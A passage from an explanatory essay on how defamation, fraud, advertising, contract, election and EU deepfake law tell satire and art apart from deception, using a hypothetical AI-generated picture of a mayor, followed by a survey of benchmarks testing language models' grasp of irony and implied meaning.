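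- **Ordinary meaning.** Do the words have a precise, commonly understood meaning? One court had allowed a claim over calling a judge "corrupt", which suggests bribery, but found "incompetent" too vague.
- **Verifiability.** Could anyone show that the statement is true or false?
- **Immediate context.** How does the rest of the article or column affect the way readers take the statement?
- **Wider setting.** What do readers expect from this kind of writing? People expect exaggeration from a soapbox orator but not from a research monograph on corruption.

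Here is how they apply to the three posts of the mayor picture.

| Factor | News-style account | Satire site | Artist's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | The mayor takes cash, which suggests a bribe | The same, with a feeble excuse | The same scene, with no stated accusation |
| Verifiability | The meeting happened or it didn't | The same, if read literally | The same, if read literally |
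| Immediate context | "Caught on camera" | A headline about recycling | "Civic Portrait No. 4" |
| Wider setting | Apparently a local news outlet | A site that publishes jokes | A page of generated pictures |

The first two factors barely separate the posts, so a court would rely mainly on the immediate context and the wider setting.

Starr gave some weight to cautious wording because it signals to readers that the writer may not know. But he accepted that it does little to soften an accusation of crime, so if the news-style account put the question "Is our mayor taking bribes?" above the picture, it would still look like a factual claim.

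In *Milkovich*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that lower courts had developed factors like these four by misreading its 1974 remark. The factors no longer lead to a special exemption for opinion, but they are still a good list of things to look at. Brennan wrote that courts would go on using the same indications to decide whether a statement implies facts, and the majority considered Diadiun's language, the column's general tenor and whether anyone could verify the charge.

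The factors also leave judges plenty of room to disagree. Five of the eleven judges in *Ollman* dissented in part. Judge Bork agreed with the result but thought the remark about Ollman's status, taken by itself, was a statement of fact. He warned against "mechanical jurisprudence", in which judges force an unusual case into categories that don't fit it. A moderation policy that gave each factor a fixed score would have the same problem.

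### How courts recognise satire

The most famous satire case involved a labeled parody that *Hustler* magazine published in 1983. It imitated Campari advertisements in which celebrities discussed their "first time", meaning their first taste of the drink. In *Hustler*'s version, the evangelist Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom read "ad parody -- not to be taken seriously", and the table of contents listed the page as fiction.

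The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because it found that nobody could reasonably understand the parody as describing actual facts about him, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Falwell had argued that the parody was too outrageous to deserve protection, but the Court thought an "outrageousness" standard would let jurors punish speech according to their own tastes. The Court accepted the jury's finding that the parody wasn't believable but did not say how much the small print had contributed, so the case doesn't establish that a label makes something a parody.

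In 1979 *Penthouse* published a story about a Miss Wyoming at the Miss America pageant. She performs oral sex on a football player and he levitates, as Petersen recounts in *Pring v. Penthouse International*. The real Miss Wyoming of 1978, Kimerli Pring, sued, and a jury awarded her $26.5 million, according to Laramie Live's *36 years ago former Miss Wyoming wins 26 million judgement against Penthouse*. An appeal court threw out the verdict in 1982. It held that the test was whether readers could reasonably take the disputed passages as describing actual facts, regardless of whether the magazine called them "fiction" or "humor". The court thought any reader would recognise the story as fantasy because it described something physically impossible.

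Impossibility is a useful cue, but the court relied on it too heavily. A reader could dismiss the levitation as impossible and still believe that the story was hinting at something about the real woman, because the sex it described was possible. The cue also doesn't help with a photorealistic picture of a mayor taking an envelope, because nothing in the scene is impossible.

The Texas Supreme Court's *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004) involved satire much closer to real news. In 1999 a Texas judge, Darlene Whitten, ordered the detention of a 13-year-old who had written a violent Halloween story for a school assignment. The *Dallas Observer* responded with an invented news report, "Stop the madness", in which Whitten jails a six-year-old for her book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. Whitten and the district attorney, Bruce Isaacks, sued. A lower appeals court sided with them because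 it found no obvious clue that the article was a joke.

The Texas Supreme Court found many clues that the article was satire. In the article, officials put the girl in ankle shackles after reviewing a disciplinary record that included spraying a boy with pineapple juice. A religious group has the acronym GOOF. In an invented quote, Whitten calls a child's book report "reason enough for panic and overreaction". The court said that a reasonable reader would consider these clues together rather than in isolation.

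The *Observer* had printed the article under the heading "News", and the lower court counted that against the paper. The Texas Supreme Court replied that the *Observer* was an irreverent weekly that had run satire in its news section before, including mock railway safety advice never to lend a handgun to a stranger. The public also still remembered the real case, so readers would have seen what the article was mocking. A disclaimer would have helped them, but the court treated it as one signal among many.

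A federal appeals court used similar evidence when it ruled for *Esquire* in *Farah v. Esquire* (2013). About three weeks after Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate, Joseph Farah published a book by Jerome Corsi that questioned whether Obama was eligible to be president. The next day, *Esquire*'s politics blog ran the headline "BREAKING: Jerome Corsi's Birther Book Pulled from Shelves!" The article claimed that Farah would pulp all 200,000 copies and offer refunds. According to Courthouse News, *Esquire* added an update 90 minutes later explaining, "for those who didn't figure it out", that the article was satire. A publisher could plausibly withdraw a discredited book, so the context mattered a lot. Quimbee's *Farah v. Esquire Magazine, Inc* notes that the blog frequently published satire as well as straight news.

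### Readers who were fooled

Some people believed the *Observer* article, and its editor later agreed that even intelligent, well-read people could have been misled. This did not help Whitten and Isaacks, because the Texas Supreme Court said that satire will inevitably mislead some readers and that the question is whether a hypothetical reasonable reader could be misled. It quoted a California ruling that courts don't decide this by "taking a poll of readers".

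The court also imagines an unusually diligent reader. When Whitten and Isaacks argued that many people form an opinion after reading a few paragraphs, the court answered that such people aren't reading reasonably. In *Farah*, the judges wrote that "it is the nature of satire that not everyone 'gets it' immediately", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press article *Federal court upholds Esquire's 'birther' article as protected political satire*.

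This tolerance must have some limit. At the hearing in the *Observer* case, one judge asked about satire so subtle that perhaps one person in a thousand would get it. The newspaper's lawyer conceded that this could decide the case, according to the Texas Supreme Court's transcript, *New York Times v. Isaacks* (2004), whose title misnames the publisher. The number of confused readers therefore seems relevant as evidence of how clear a joke was, though courts won't simply count them.

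Assuming a diligent reader makes sense when a court is deciding whether to make a newspaper pay damages. The assumption fits social media less well, because people there often see a headline and a picture and never open the article. A moderator that assumes every user reads to the end will underestimate how many take a satirical post as news, but if it judges posts by how the least attentive user would read them, it will remove a lot of satire. Surveys can measure how often readers are fooled, but they can't determine which readers a platform should write its rules for.

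### What the publisher knew

Even if a reasonable reader would take an article as fact, the person suing must usually prove something about the publisher's state of mind. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to show "actual malice", which means the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term doesn't refer to spite. Recklessness means the publisher actually had serious doubts about the truth, so carelessness isn't enough.

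The Supreme Court later extended the rule to other public figures. Private individuals need to prove some fault, but it can be less serious. If the mayor picture also showed an identifiable waiter holding the door, the waiter could therefore have an easier case than the mayor. (Fraud law has its own requirement of a guilty state of mind, called scienter.)

Applied literally, the actual malice rule would be disastrous for satirists, because they always know that their stories are false. Whitten and Isaacks argued for exactly this result. The Texas Supreme Court rejected it, pointing out that *Hustler* had also known that its interview was invented and had still won. It changed what the publisher has to know:

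| | What the publisher must have known or recklessly disregarded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary news report | That the statement was false |
| Satire | That people could reasonably interpret the article as stating actual facts |

The higher court's test is close to asking about communicative intent, but a little broader. The trial judge would have required proof that the newspaper *intended* reasonable readers to take the article literally. Under the higher court's test, a publisher who didn't want to deceive anyone could still lose by recklessly ignoring the risk of doing so.

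The court then considered the journalists' conduct. Rose Farley, who wrote the article, swore that she and an editor had discussed whether to make it a prank that fooled readers or something outrageous enough to let them in on the joke. They chose the second. The editor-in-chief, Julie Lyons, said they made the girl six because a child that young can't be detained. After publication, Lyons answered every reader who asked about the article and changed the online heading to "satire", and the next issue explained the joke. The Texas Supreme Court treated these corrections as evidence against malice. It gave no weight to Lyons's later admission that people could have been misled, because only her beliefs at the time of publication counted.

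The journalists also admitted that they wanted to ridicule Whitten and Isaacks. The court held that this was irrelevant, because actual malice concerns a publisher's attitude to the truth, not to the person. *Hustler*'s publisher, Larry Flynt, had testified that he wanted to "assassinate" Falwell's integrity, and he still won. Moderators should therefore treat hostile language as poor evidence that a post is presented as fact, since satirists are often hostile to their targets and a competent hoaxer may write in a neutral tone.

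The two tests can give different answers. Suppose a satirist thinks the joke in a piece about the mayor is obvious, but the piece is so dry that a reasonable reader would believe it. The piece fails the reasonable-reader test, yet the mayor can't prove actual malice. Now suppose a hoaxer tries to convince the town that the mayor is a lizard. Speech act theorists would call this a dishonest assertion. A court would probably dismiss the case without examining the hoaxer's intentions, because no reasonable reader would believe the claim. Defamation courts are deciding when someone should have to pay damages for a message, not trying to classify every message correctly.

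### Does parody need a label?

Anthony Novak's parody led to a criminal trial instead of a libel suit. He created a Facebook page that looked like the official page of the Parma, Ohio, police department. Its posts offered free abortions in police vans and advertised a "Pedophile Reform event" whose participants would become honorary police officers. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Hands Qualified Immunity To Cops Who Arrested Someone* reports that the police received 10 calls about the page in 12 hours. Officers arrested Novak, and prosecutors charged him with disrupting public services. A jury acquitted him, and he sued the city and the officers.

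At first, most of Novak's case was allowed to proceed. Judge Thapar (2019), in *Novak v. City of Parma*, wrote that the page had "delighted, disgusted, and confused", and judged it by how a reasonable reader would understand it, not the "most gullible person on Facebook". According to *Novak v. Parma* by the Institute for Justice, which represents Novak, the court also said that parody doesn't have to "spoil its own punchline" with a disclaimer.

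The outcome changed once both sides had presented their evidence. In *Novak v. City of Parma*, the trial judge in the Northern District of Ohio found that the evidence didn't support Novak's "one-sided portrayal" of the police investigation. Judge Thapar (2022) then ruled in *Novak v. Parma* that Novak could not recover damages because the officers had reasonably believed they were acting within the law.

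Novak asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case, and the satirical newspaper *The Onion* filed a brief in his support. *The Onion* argued that parody works by looking real enough to trick readers at first, so that they then "laugh at their own gullibility" (quoted in History News Network, *The Writer of "The Onion" SCOTUS Brief Takes Parody Seriously*). A disclaimer at the top would prevent this. Weintraub's *Area Man Defends the Rights of Satirists* (2022) reports that the brief also quoted Mark Twain, who held that the teller of a humorous story should be grave and hide any suspicion that it is funny. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

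The opposing view depends on Novak's efforts to hide that his page was fake. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Court of Appeals Rules in Favor of City in Facebook Parody Case* (2022) notes that he deleted comments calling it a fake. When the real department posted a warning about the imposter page, he copied the warning onto his own page, which made it harder to tell which one was official. People rely on police pages for accurate information, so the case for stopping an imitator who hides the truth is stronger than the case for punishing a satirist who leaves out a label.

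*The Onion*'s argument depends on readers eventually realising they've been tricked, and deleting other people's corrections makes this less likely. Novak's defenders could answer that the posts were absurd enough for readers to get the joke, and that a comment saying "this is fake" spoils it just as a label would. A notice can also come late or be inconspicuous, like *Esquire*'s update or *Hustler*'s small print. These compromises work less well online, because a screenshot of the original post won't include an update added 90 minutes later.

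### What a model could take from the courts

A model could attempt most of the reasonable-reader test if it had the post and enough context. It could work out what the words accuse someone of, whether anyone could check the accusation, and whether the details become more and more absurd. To do what the Texas court did with "Stop the madness", it would also need the publication's earlier work and news of the controversy behind the joke, and a screenshot of a single article contains neither.

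A model would need different evidence to judge the publisher's state of mind. Farley's conversation with her editor took place before publication, and the article contains no evidence of it. Courts can compel people to answer questions about such things under oath. The Texas court accepted the journalists' sworn statements because they were detailed and consistent, and because the other side had a fair chance to contradict them. A moderator usually has only the account holder's own description of the account, and the word "satire" in a biography meets none of those conditions.

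A platform could give a moderator some useful evidence, such as records of edits, replies and deleted comments. These could show whether an account corrects confused readers, as the *Observer* did, or deletes other people's corrections. Deletion wouldn't rule out parody, though, because Novak was a parodist and he deleted corrections.

Platforms that borrow the test should also consider the burden of proof. In a case like the mayor's, the person suing has to prove that the statement was false and, by clear and convincing evidence, that the publisher acted with actual malice. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the publisher wins. A moderator that removed every post it thought slightly more likely than not to be a factual accusation would take down satire that a court would protect, even if it read each post as a judge would.

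## How do fraud, advertising and deepfake laws separate deception from jest and art?

Defamation law protects the mayor, but a fabricated picture can also harm the people who believe it by leading them to give money, buy something or miss a vote. Other laws deal with these harms, and they differ on whether the speaker's intent matters.

Suppose the news-style account adds to its post, "Help us take him to court. Donate now." A resident sends $50, and the account's owner keeps the money. The post may now be fraud as well as libel.

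### What a fraud victim has to prove

Under common law, which judges have built up through their decisions, the resident would usually need to prove six things to win damages.

| Element | In the mayor case |
|---|---|
| False representation | The post reports a bribe that never happened |
| Materiality | The bribe matters to people deciding whether to donate |
| Scienter (a guilty state of mind) | The owner knows the report is false or is reckless about its truth |
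| Intent to induce reliance | The owner wants people to donate because they believe it |
| Justifiable reliance | The resident donated because of the report and had no good reason to distrust it |
| Loss | The resident is $50 poorer |

A hoaxer differs from a satirist in intending people to rely on a false statement. As in libel, knowing that the statement is false doesn't distinguish them. A satire site may ask for donations under its headline about recycling, but it isn't trying to get them by making readers believe the story.

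The law deliberately makes all this hard to prove. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates, Inc.* (2003), professional fundraisers had kept 85% of the money they collected for a veterans' charity. One donor said they had told her that 90% or more went to the veterans. The Supreme Court let Illinois sue them for fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. But it stressed that a false statement alone isn't enough. Illinois would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the fundraisers knew a material statement was false, intended to mislead donors and succeeded.

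The Court had previously struck down three laws that tried to prevent charity fraud by limiting fundraising costs. One barred charities from asking for money unless they spent at least 75% of their receipts on charitable purposes. High costs can accompany fraud, but an honest charity may also have them if its cause is unpopular or its appeals educate the public. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, for example, used its fundraising calls to urge people to choose a sober driver. A moderator that removed every AI-generated picture of a politician would repeat the mistake behind those laws, because the news-style account and the artist's page both post such pictures.

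Materiality also limits fraud. *Neder v. United States* (1999) concerned a Florida lawyer and property developer who used shell companies and inflated land prices to obtain bank loans. The federal laws against mail, wire and bank fraud don't mention materiality, but the Supreme Court held that they require it, because "defraud" already had a settled legal meaning when Congress used the word. Under a standard definition the Court cited, a fact is material if a reasonable person would consider it important in deciding what to do. It is also material if the speaker knows, or has reason to know, that this particular listener is likely to consider it important, even if a reasonable person wouldn't.

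Fraud law can therefore protect credulous people whom libel law ignores. The lizard hoax would probably not count as libel. But if the hoaxer collects money from people he knows will take the hoax seriously, to fund a campaign against lizard mayors, the lie is material to them. Federal prosecutors don't have to show that the victims' reliance was justifiable, or even that anyone relied on the lie, because the crime is the scheme to defraud.

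Prosecutors don't have to prove a financial loss either, though someone suing for damages for deceit does. In *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), a contractor had won painting work in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a disadvantaged business. The painting was satisfactory, but the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions. The Court left open exactly how important a lie has to be, but repeated that a wire fraudster must be trying to obtain money or property. The news-style account therefore isn't committing wire fraud if it lies only to turn voters against the mayor and never asks for anything.

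### Deceptive advertising needs no intent

Companies can break US advertising law without meaning to mislead anyone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, explained its approach in a letter to Congress. The FTC (1983) treats a commercial claim, omission or practice as deceptive if:

- it is likely to mislead consumers;
- those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
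- it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

None of these concerns the advertiser's state of mind. Intent can still serve as evidence, because the FTC presumes an interpretation is reasonable if the advertiser meant to convey it.

The FTC looks at the "net impression" that the whole advertisement makes. The court in the Texas satire case expected a reasonable reader to finish the article, but the FTC accepts that reasonable consumers may glance only at a headline, so accurate text below it may not correct a false impression. Fine print and routine disclaimers may not correct it either. In a later policy on advertisements that look like something else, such as news, the FTC (2016) applied the net impression test to their format as well as their claims.

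Advertisers don't have to prevent every misunderstanding. A bakery can sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe that it all comes from Denmark. The FTC also generally ignores "puffery", exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. But it objected when a company called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the rest of the advertisement made people more likely to believe that the antenna was superior.

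An advertisement is deceptive, however, if it materially misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers. The FTC does not define that minority as a percentage. It accepts surveys as evidence of how people understand a claim, whereas the Texas court refused to decide a satire case by polling readers. Suppose a survey found that 20% of reasonable readers took the recycling headline as news. A libel court could still rule for the satire site, but the FTC might act against a company that misled the same share of its customers about a product.

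The FTC's approach is attractive for AI moderation because a model can estimate a post's likely effect without knowing what the author was thinking. But it would be too strict as a general rule for satire, because making a satirical post clearer may ruin the joke, while a company usually loses little by clarifying an advertisement. The FTC's rule also covers only commercial practices, so it wouldn't apply to a satire site's ordinary headlines.

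### When is an offer a joke?

Contract law has its own way of deciding whether someone was serious. In the Virginia case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), W. O. Lucy offered $50,000 for A. H. Zehmer's farm while the two were drinking at Zehmer's restaurant. Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant bill, and he and his wife signed it. He later claimed he had been bluffing and had told his wife so under his breath.

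Virginia's highest court ordered the couple to sell. Zehmer had discussed the terms at length and had rewritten the agreement so that his wife could sign too. Lucy believed the offer was genuine, and a reasonable person in his position would have too. The court held that people must be judged by what they outwardly express and not by a secret intention, so Zehmer's whisper didn't help him. A joke that the speaker hides from the audience also lacks the communicative intent of a joke, because the speaker doesn't want the audience to recognise it.

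PepsiCo, which had made the joke, won under the same test in *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999). Its television commercial showed products that customers could get with Pepsi Points, including a T-shirt for 75 points. It ended with a teenager landing a Harrier fighter jet at his school and the caption "Harrier Fighter 7,000,000 Pepsi Points". Customers could buy extra points for ten cents each, so John Leonard sent in 15 points and a cheque for about $700,000. He sued when PepsiCo refused to give him a jet.

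Judge Kimba Wood ruled that no reasonable person would have taken PepsiCo's commercial as an offer of a jet. She reasoned that the boy was an unlikely pilot, that no school would provide landing space for a jet, and that the Harrier is used to attack targets on the ground and in the air. She also found the price absurdly low for an aircraft that cost about $23 million. PepsiCo later raised the price to 700 million points and added the words "Just Kidding", but it won the case over the original commercial, which had neither change.

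A model with enough general knowledge could use much of this evidence. It could compare the two prices and recognise that taking a fighter jet to school is absurd. The mayor picture contains no such clues because it shows nothing implausible.

Leonard wanted a jury that included members of the "Pepsi Generation" to decide whether the offer was serious, but Wood decided the question herself. The FTC, by contrast, judges an advertisement aimed at a particular group, such as children or doctors, from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group. Moderators could apply the same test to posts written for a small community that shares a running joke, though it gives less guidance once a post has spread beyond that community.

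### Memes that told people to vote by text

Douglass Mackey posted about politics on Twitter as "Ricky Vaughn" and had 51,000 followers by September 2016. On 1 and 2 November, days before the presidential election, he posted two images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters to vote by texting "Hillary" to 59925, which was not a valid way to vote. He also reposted a similar image.

According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Mackey* (2025), about 5,000 people texted the number in the memes, although similar memes were already circulating elsewhere. About 98% of them received an automatic reply stating that the ad was not connected with the Clinton campaign. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Mackey's tweets had tricked anyone into not voting properly.

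Prosecutors charged Mackey under Section 241, a federal law against conspiring to injure people in the exercise of their rights. At his trial in 2023, he said he had thought anyone who saw the memes would know you can't vote from home. He said he wanted to "rile up" the media and the Clinton campaign. The jury told the judge it could not agree, but convicted him after she instructed it to keep trying. She sentenced him to seven months in prison.

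The appeal court reversed the conviction in July 2025 and ordered an acquittal because prosecutors hadn't produced enough evidence that Mackey knowingly joined a conspiracy. Their case relied on a private Twitter group called the War Room, where members had discussed how to make such memes more believable. Mackey belonged to the group but hadn't posted there in the two weeks before his tweets. Only 12 of the group's messages concerned the plan, at a time when members were posting more than 600 a day, and prosecutors had no adequate evidence that he had seen any of the 12. He had downloaded his two images from 4chan, a public message board.

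The Second Circuit didn't rule on whether the memes were satire, so the acquittal doesn't mean that they were. The court assumed without deciding that Section 241 could cover this kind of conspiracy. It said that Mackey may have individually intended to make voters cast invalid ballots. But Section 241 applies only to conspiracies, so he wouldn't have broken it by posting the memes on his own, even with that intent.

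The judges considered that other people might share the same image purely as satire, or because they had been fooled and wanted to help. The judges also noted that the image Mackey reposted came with the hashtag "#MAGA", Donald Trump's slogan, which they thought didn't fit an attempt to deceive Clinton supporters. The hashtag is reasonable evidence of what the poster wanted but weaker evidence of the effect, because a reader scrolling quickly might see the number and miss the hashtag.

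A platform can remove false voting instructions without proving a conspiracy. It can reasonably adopt a stricter rule for them than for political satire in general, because a reader who believes them may not learn the truth until it is too late to vote. Twitter first decided that Mackey's tweet broke no rules, then reversed itself after news organisations covered the story.

### California's election deepfake laws

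In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes videos as "Mr Reagan", released a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it parody, but Elon Musk shared it without that label. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on deceptive election media, and Kohls sued the state.

California's AB 2839 let candidates and others sue people who distributed certain fabricated election content near an election. It covered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, if the distributor knew the content was false or was reckless about whether it was. A knowledge requirement gives satirists little protection because they know their content is false, so the Texas court had adapted the one in libel law. California instead exempted parody that carried a label in text at least as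 large as the largest other text in the video.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024. He found that a label of the required size would fill the screen in Kohls's video and obscure its message. He also thought the law covered far too much protected speech and that people could answer false political content with their own speech. In August 2025 he struck the law down under the First Amendment.

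The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. It exempted satire and parody even when they weren't labeled as such, so platforms would have had to work out which posts were satire. Mendez struck it down in August 2025 on a different ground, holding that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He therefore didn't decide whether it also violated the right to free speech.

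California tried protecting only labelled parody and protecting all parody. The first approach is easy for a moderator to apply but punishes deadpan jokes, while the second requires the moderator to recognise parody, which is difficult. An author's label may also disappear when someone else shares the work, as it did when Musk shared Kohls's video.

### The European Union's lighter duty for art and satire

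Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required "deployers" to disclose deepfakes, with allowances for art and satire. Deployers are people and organisations that use an AI system other than for personal, non-professional activities. The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, recording or video made or altered with AI that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful. Breaking the rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

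The duty is lighter when a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". The deployer still has to disclose that the work contains AI-generated or altered content, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil its display or enjoyment. A film-maker might put the notice in the credits instead of across the picture.

If the three accounts in the mayor example were professional deployers in the EU, the news-style account would have to make a clear disclosure. The artist could probably use a discreet note beside "Civic Portrait No. 4". It's less clear whether the satire site could do the same, because its picture has to belong to an *evidently* satirical work and the Act doesn't define "evidently". The site's name and its other stories might be enough, but a deadpan satirist with an unfamiliar account could have to meet the full disclosure duty.

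This disclosure concerns how someone made the content, not what they use it for. The news-style account could label its image "AI-generated" and still falsely report that the mayor took a bribe, and its caption might even claim that the picture reconstructs a real meeting. A moderator should therefore not treat compliance with Article 50(4) as proof that a post is honest, or a missing notice as proof that its author meant to deceive.

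Article 50 also requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives guidance on marking and labelling. *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (Masnick, 2026) argues that a watermark reduces many uses of AI to a yes-or-no question. The Code doesn't require disclosure for text that a model only translated or tidied up, but the AI company Anthropic watermarks it. Masnick expects people to use the marks to accuse honest writers of cheating. He also argues that fears about deepfakes were overblown, which is more debatable. His objection to the watermark holds even if he is wrong about that, because the same mark would appear on all three copies of the mayor picture.

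### Satire and risk on large platforms

Article 50(4) applies to the people who use AI, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places duties on platforms. Those with more than 45 million users must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from disinformation, while respecting freedom of expression. *The Disinformation Dilemma* (Enarsson, 2025) points out that the DSA itself never mentions satire. A code of conduct attached to it excludes satire and parody from disinformation, but a platform has to recognise satire before it can apply the exclusion. In the first half of 2025, the largest platforms made 52% of their moderation decisions entirely by automated means.

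Enarsson looks for guidance in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression in Article 10, and EU courts have to take its rulings into account. It has never directly decided a case about disinformation disguised as satire, but it has decided cases about false political claims and about satire, and two of them resemble the mayor example.

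In *Staniszewski v. Poland* (2021), a journalist claimed that a mayor had chosen a village to host a festival in order to win votes there. The court found that Poland had not violated the journalist's rights, because he had no adequate factual basis for the claim and hadn't checked it with proper care. In *Alves da Silva v. Portugal* (2009), a puppet show at a festival portrayed a politician as corrupt. The court considered the show clearly satirical and held that the politician had to tolerate it even if he took it literally. Both speakers had accused a politician of misconduct, but only the journalist had presented the accusation as news.

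The court also places a fair amount of trust in readers to recognize satire. Austrian courts had punished the publisher of a satirical article about an injured athlete, partly because an unfocused reader might miss the irony. In *Nikowitz and Verlagsgruppe News GmbH v. Austria* (2007), the Strasbourg court disagreed, pointing to the headings and the caption beside the athlete's photograph. Enarsson warns that this trust may not suit social media, where a meme can appear outside its original context.

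Offensive art can receive legal protection. An Austrian exhibition included a painting of 34 public figures in sexual positions, and one of them, a politician, obtained a court order against it. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the exhibitors by four votes to three, finding that the painting "obviously did not aim to reflect or even to suggest reality". That reasoning applies less well to a photorealistic AI image than to a grotesque painting.

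Intent matters in many of these rulings. The Strasbourg court has protected even untrue statements when the speaker wanted to raise a genuine concern about someone in public office. Enarsson concludes that satire with a clearly malicious purpose should get less protection, and warns of a "satire loophole" that lets people hide disinformation behind jokes. But because a platform often can't tell who first posted a meme or why, she suggests that how far a post spreads, and whether it belongs to a disinformation campaign, may matter more than intent when platforms assess risk. Some scholars go further and want the court to put harm before intent too.

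Harm is easier to observe than intent, but if platforms rely on it, a satirist whose joke becomes popular could lose protection because strangers shared it as news. A platform can reduce this problem by using reach to choose which posts to review carefully, then using context and intent to decide what to do with each one. It could label the copy that presents the mayor picture as news and leave the satirist's original alone.

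### The legal tests compared

| Law | Whose viewpoint counts | Is intent needed? | What context counts | What follows for a moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A reasonable reader | For public figures, knowledge or recklessness | The whole item, the publication and the news behind it | Check where the item appeared before judging it |
| Civil fraud | The victim, whose reliance must be justifiable | Yes, including intent to induce reliance | What the speaker knew, said and stood to gain | Look for requests for money, but don't infer fraud from falsity alone |
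| FTC deception standard | A reasonable consumer, or a reasonable member of the target group | No | The overall impression, including format and headline | Judge paid advertisements by what a hurried viewer would understand |
| Contract offers | A reasonable person in the listener's position | Secret intent is irrelevant | Words, conduct, price and plausibility | Give little weight to a later claim of "only joking" |
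| Section 241 (*Mackey*) | The court, looking at what the accused knew | Yes, a knowing agreement with others | Private messages, timing and similar posts | Don't treat the acquittal as proof that the memes were satire |
| California's AB 2839 (struck down) | A reasonable person viewing the media | Knowledge or recklessness | Mainly whether parody carried a large label | Don't protect only the parody that has a label |
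| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Anyone who might take the content as authentic | No | Whether it belongs to an evidently artistic or satirical work | Treat an AI notice as evidence of origin, not of purpose |
| European Convention, Article 10 | The average reader | Relevant but not decisive | Tone, setting and contribution to public debate | Give political satire strong protection |
| Digital Services Act | A platform assessing risks to society | No | Reach, elections and signs of a campaign | Use likely harm to decide which posts to review first |

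## Can language models work out what a speaker means?

Judges can apply the legal tests because they can work out from a message and its context what its author is doing. An AI moderator needs the same ability. Researchers have mostly measured this ability with short stories about everyday conversation. These can show whether a model understands ordinary irony and hints before it is used to judge satire.

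### Tests built from short stories

Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, compared seven models with 374 people. In one of their multiple-choice items, two children are fighting in the back seat of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The test asks what he wanted to convey and offers four answers:

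- He doesn't want to listen to the arguing (the ironic meaning).
- He enjoys listening to the fight (the literal meaning).
- The air conditioning is keeping them cool (a loose association with "pleasant").
- He has remembered his wife's birthday (unrelated).

The best models did well overall, and when they were wrong, they mostly chose the literal answer. They were weakest on irony, jokes, and replies that break a conversational rule, such as praising the coffee to dodge a question.

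A model might pass the item about the father without considering what he thinks. The story contains "fighting", the remark contains "pleasant", and cheerful remarks about unpleasant things are often sarcastic in ordinary writing, so the model could pass by choosing the gloomiest answer. When Hu and colleagues deleted the stories, accuracy fell most on irony for both models and people, so the models were using the context. But the models still did reasonably well on most tasks when the words of the story were shuffled. This suggests they relied partly on which words were present, although nobody tested people on the shuffled stories.

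Two years later, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* that GPT-4 scored higher than people on tests of irony and hints. They also rewrote the published test items, keeping the logic but changing the content, and GPT-4 did about as well on the new hints as on the old ones. So it had not simply memorised the answers, though it may have recognised a familiar kind of story.

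GPT-4 did worse than people at spotting a faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells Jill that the curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. When the researchers asked whether it was more *likely* that she knew or didn't know, it got every item right. An AI moderator that replies "unclear" about a satirical post may likewise have a good guess that it hasn't given.

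A better way to catch a model that relies on familiar wording is to change what the characters know while keeping their words the same. "Can you open the window?" is normally a request. But if the handle is broken, and each person knows that the other knows, it is more likely a real question about whether the window still opens. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, ran 200 simulated conversations of this kind. GPT-4o-mini often chose an action for the listener that didn't fit what the characters believed. It was a small model even in 2024, so the method will probably stay relevant longer than the score.

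### Harder tests of newer models

In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) also kept the wording fixed, putting the same question into several situations and asking models what the speaker was implying. On 400 hard items, people averaged 88%, OpenAI's o3 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%. They chose those items partly because models and people disagreed about them, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary conversation. On the full set, better prompts raised GPT-5-mini from 71% to 81%, close to GPT-4o's 82%, but had little or no effect on larger models.

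Tests that use real social media comments are closer to a moderator's work. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Really Didn't Get That?*, collected indirect and playful comments from four Chinese platforms and wrote 4,735 questions about them, each with five possible answers. Eight models averaged 69%, while people scored 91% on a random sample of 300 questions. When the models saw only the comment, without the post and replies before it, their average fell to 30%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers had selected comments that needed context, which explains some of that drop.

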